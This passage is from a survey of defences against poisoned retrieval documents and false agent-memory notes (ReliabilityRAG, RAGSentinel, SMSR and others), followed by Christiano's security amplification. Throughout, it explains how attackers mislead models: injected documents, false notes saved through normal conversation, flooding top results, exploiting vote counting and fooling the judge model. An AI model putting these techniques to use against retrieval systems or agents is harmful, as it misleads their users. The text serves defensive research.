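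*SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different attack. Reading documents separately and voting reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five documents and to 31.4% with ten. Two further defences lowered the rate to 21.3%, but the system took eleven times as long to respond.

Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and holding a vote on each. Asked where a film's director was born, the system would first identify the director and then find the birthplace. But a wrong first answer makes the second vote about the wrong person. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each step, and corrupting either one spoils the result, the attack succeeds 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time.

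### Dividing the documents only to choose among them

Some later defences examine documents separately but let the model read the chosen ones together. ReliabilityRAG, from a team that includes three of RobustRAG's developers, works this way. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe the procedure:

1. A copy answers the question from each document alone.
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
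3. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If there is a tie, it prefers documents that the search engine ranked higher.
4. The main model reads that set together and writes the final answer.

This recovers most of the accuracy that RobustRAG loses. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attack, the lowest-ranked document contained a prompt injection. The biography scores are another model's ratings out of 100.

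| System | News questions, no attack | News questions, attack | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents read together | 77% | 64% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 70% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 76% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

If the contradiction checker never errs, the system selects exactly the good documents whenever they are in the majority. With an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a bad document falls exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are bad and the checker's error rates stay below certain limits. With eight good documents and two bad ones, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of good answers. With 40 good documents, the limit is one in 80.

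The checker was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests use three labels and general sentences, so they do not directly measure the required error rates, but they give little reason to think the condition holds. An error can also do more damage here than in a plain vote, where a bad document controls one vote, because a bad document that gets past this checker reaches the model that writes the final answer.

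RAGSentinel, a defence by Quan and colleagues, selects documents without asking for separate answers. A small separate model reads the question with each document. RAGSentinel measures how each document changes that model's internal numbers and discards documents whose effect differs from that of the majority. With one bad document in ten, attacks succeeded 3% to 11% of the time. Without an attack, average accuracy on HotpotQA was 66%, ten points higher than RobustRAG's. The guarantee holds only if most documents are good and their effects are similar to one another and clearly different from those of every bad document. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that some false documents may not differ in this way. They also assume that the attacker cannot query the separate model.

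### When the attacker supplies many documents

All these limits apply to the number of documents, regardless of how many people wrote them. An attacker who publishes six of the top ten pages gets six votes and wins even if the other four pages all agree. Quan and colleagues found that once four of the ten documents were bad, the attacker's answer appeared more often than the correct one.

Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it hard to get many pages into the top results, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. This argument is reasonable for popular questions on a major search engine, but weaker for an obscure question that only a few pages discuss, or for a collection of documents that anyone can add to.

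### Random samples from an agent's memory

Another way to divide the input is to give each copy a random sample of it. If each copy reads three of ten documents, there are 120 possible samples. One bad document leaves 84 of them (70%) clean, and two bad documents leave only 56 (47%) clean.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use this count in a defence that requires more than half of the groups to be clean. Their system represents each group as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds a group near the centre of the majority and passes on a weighted average of its documents. They prove that bad documents can shift this representation only so far, but a small shift can still make the answer wrong. For example, "The limit is $5,000" and "The limit is $50,000" probably have similar representations.

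*SMSR* (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval; Sharma, 2026) applies random sampling to agents that save notes from past conversations and consult them when answering later users. An attacker who uses the agent normally may get it to save a false note, such as an incorrect spending limit. SMSR first cryptographically signs every note the agent saves through its normal process and ignores unsigned notes. In Sharma's tests, this stopped every attack that wrote directly to the database. Signing cannot stop a false note that the agent saved through its normal process.

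For those notes, the system retrieves the 20 most relevant ones and draws five at random. It does this five times and produces an answer from each sample. If one of the 20 notes is false, each sample has a 5/20 = 25% chance of including it. On the assumption that the false note always misleads a copy that reads it and never affects the others, the attack wins a majority with probability

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%.

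| False notes among 20 | Samples that include at least one | Limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

The share of contaminated samples plays the same role here as p(x), so with three false notes, a single random sample would be safer than a vote among five.

Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0% over 450 trials with one false note among 20. In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, which then wrote the false note itself. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. SMSR needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. Judging from the reported totals, there were apparently only 20 such questions per setting, so the drop may be a single answer. A simpler defence, which compares the agent's answer with one produced without any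 notes, let 3.8% of attacks succeed, but it has no proven limit on attack success.

### The consistent-minority effect

The way a system counts answers can undo the benefit of dividing the input. Suppose two of the five samples contain the false note, and both produce the answer "The limit is $50,000". The three clean samples do not state the limit, so each produces a differently worded answer saying that it is unknown. If the system counts only identical text as agreement, the false answer gets two votes and each of the other answers gets one. Sharma calls this the consistent-minority effect. Researchers already knew that different wording could split a vote, but an attacker benefits from it because a specific false claim tends to be worded the same way each time.

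SMSR avoids the effect by using a model to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and then counting the labels. In the example, "neither" wins by three votes to two, so the user is not misled but learns nothing about the limit.

Sharma compared counting exact strings with counting verdicts on the same answers, in one run of 15 scenarios with ten genuine notes and one false one. The attack succeeded in 93.3% of the scenarios with exact strings and 13.3% with verdicts. The verdict figure was lucky, since attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time over 30 repetitions. Sharma did not repeat the test with exact strings, but if their rate stayed near 93%, counting verdicts cut the attacker's success by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of seven seen in the single run.

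The proven limit covers only cases in which more than half of the answers are malicious, but the system returns whichever of the three verdicts is most common. With seven samples, "malicious" could win by three votes to two and two. The judge also reads every answer, so an answer written to mislead it could corrupt the count. Sharma leaves tests of this to future work. If the judge could reliably recognise malicious answers, the system could discard them and would have little need for a vote. A system could instead group answers that mean the same thing, as the one in *SilentRetrieval* does, but it would then depend on grouping them correctly.

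### Security amplification

Christiano's reliability amplification was meant to make an agent's random failures rarer. In October 2016 he proposed a companion method, security amplification, for inputs on which an otherwise good agent is likely to fail. He measured security by how difficult it is to find such an input rather than how often one occurs. If finding one would take impractically long, the input should never matter.

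He hoped to increase this difficulty in rounds. Each round would combine many copies of an agent into a system that is harder to attack, then train a new agent to imitate that system. This could remove weaknesses that the first agent had learned from people, but not those that the training introduced.

His method for combining the copies, meta-execution, divides the input much more finely than RAG defences do, so no copy reads all of it. A copy might receive only a message such as "a sentence made of the words [x]", where [x] stands for a list it has not seen. It can ask about the first word, and another copy that has read only that word replies. From such replies, the first copy can work out that the sentence says some person is not doing some activity, without reading the sentence. The copies also divide the reasoning, so none of them follows the whole process.

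Christiano tested the idea against three imagined weaknesses.

Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". If each copy sees one word at a time, none reads the phrase in the input. A copy might still write the phrase to another copy by chance, and an attacker could try to make this happen. Christiano therefore suggested that copies choose their wording partly at random, so that an attacker cannot force a particular unusual phrase. Reliability amplification would then have to handle the small remaining chance that a copy writes it. This approach fails for a common phrase such as "one more", which the copies could hardly avoid writing.

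A very intelligent system might construct an argument that convinces people of something false. Splitting the argument into words does not help, because some copy eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano proposed judging the argument more abstractly, by having one copy decide how to check whether [x] follows from [a] and [b] instead of reading the argument and asking whether it feels right. Other copies carry out the check, and a copy can then examine a record of the steps and judge whether they justify the conclusion. An argument that works by flattery or confusion may not persuade a copy that sees only that record.

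People answer some questions by intuition and cannot explain how. Most of these intuitions may be sound, but an attacker could build an argument that depends on an unsound one. Christiano's example was a thought experiment about simulations and torture that makes a person panic and answer irrationally. No copy can break such a judgement into smaller steps. The system can vary the surrounding argument and check whether the answer changes, but if every version depends on the same unsound intuition, identical copies will all make the same mistake.

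### An argument that convinces at every level

The compelling argument leads to what Christiano called a fixed point. Suppose an argument convinces one copy, the record of that copy's evaluation convinces a second, the record of the second copy's evaluation convinces a third, and so on without end. Further rounds of security amplification would then add no protection, because an attacker would never need to do more work than finding this one argument.

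Christiano found it very hard to think of a plausible example of an argument that survives every examination. He also doubted that such an argument should count as an attack, since it may be convincing for good reasons.

That defence works against errors of reasoning but not against false facts. If a forged letter says that a supplier has changed banks, the conclusion that the next payment should go to the new account is valid, and a record of the reasoning will look sound at every level. The argument may not be unreasonably compelling by Christiano's standard, but the payment still goes to the attacker.

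### Why meta-execution is not enough

Christiano later added a note to the proposal saying that meta-execution clearly could not work on its own, though he still thought the general approach was plausible. He gave no reason in the note, but his other remarks suggest some.

He had already called it an open question whether meta-execution could work at all, and said that even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it had made a system more secure. He later wrote that related methods seem to depend on whether a large enough team of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of sound reasoning are beyond any such team. Smaller pieces give an attacker less room to mislead a copy, but pieces small enough to be safe may leave the copy too little information to judge competently, as when RobustRAG's copies each read one document for a question that needed two.

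One reader also objected that meta-execution builds a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy itself may not behave well. Each copy may answer its small question correctly while the rules for combining the answers produce a bad decision. An attacker could then target those rules without misleading any copy.

Christiano pointed out that people could test these ideas by acting as the copies. He had tried meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer, which made him more optimistic about dividing up reasoning but left him unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming. Unlike dwimmer, the RAG experiments test against attackers, but they divide only the documents, and each copy still reads all of its share.
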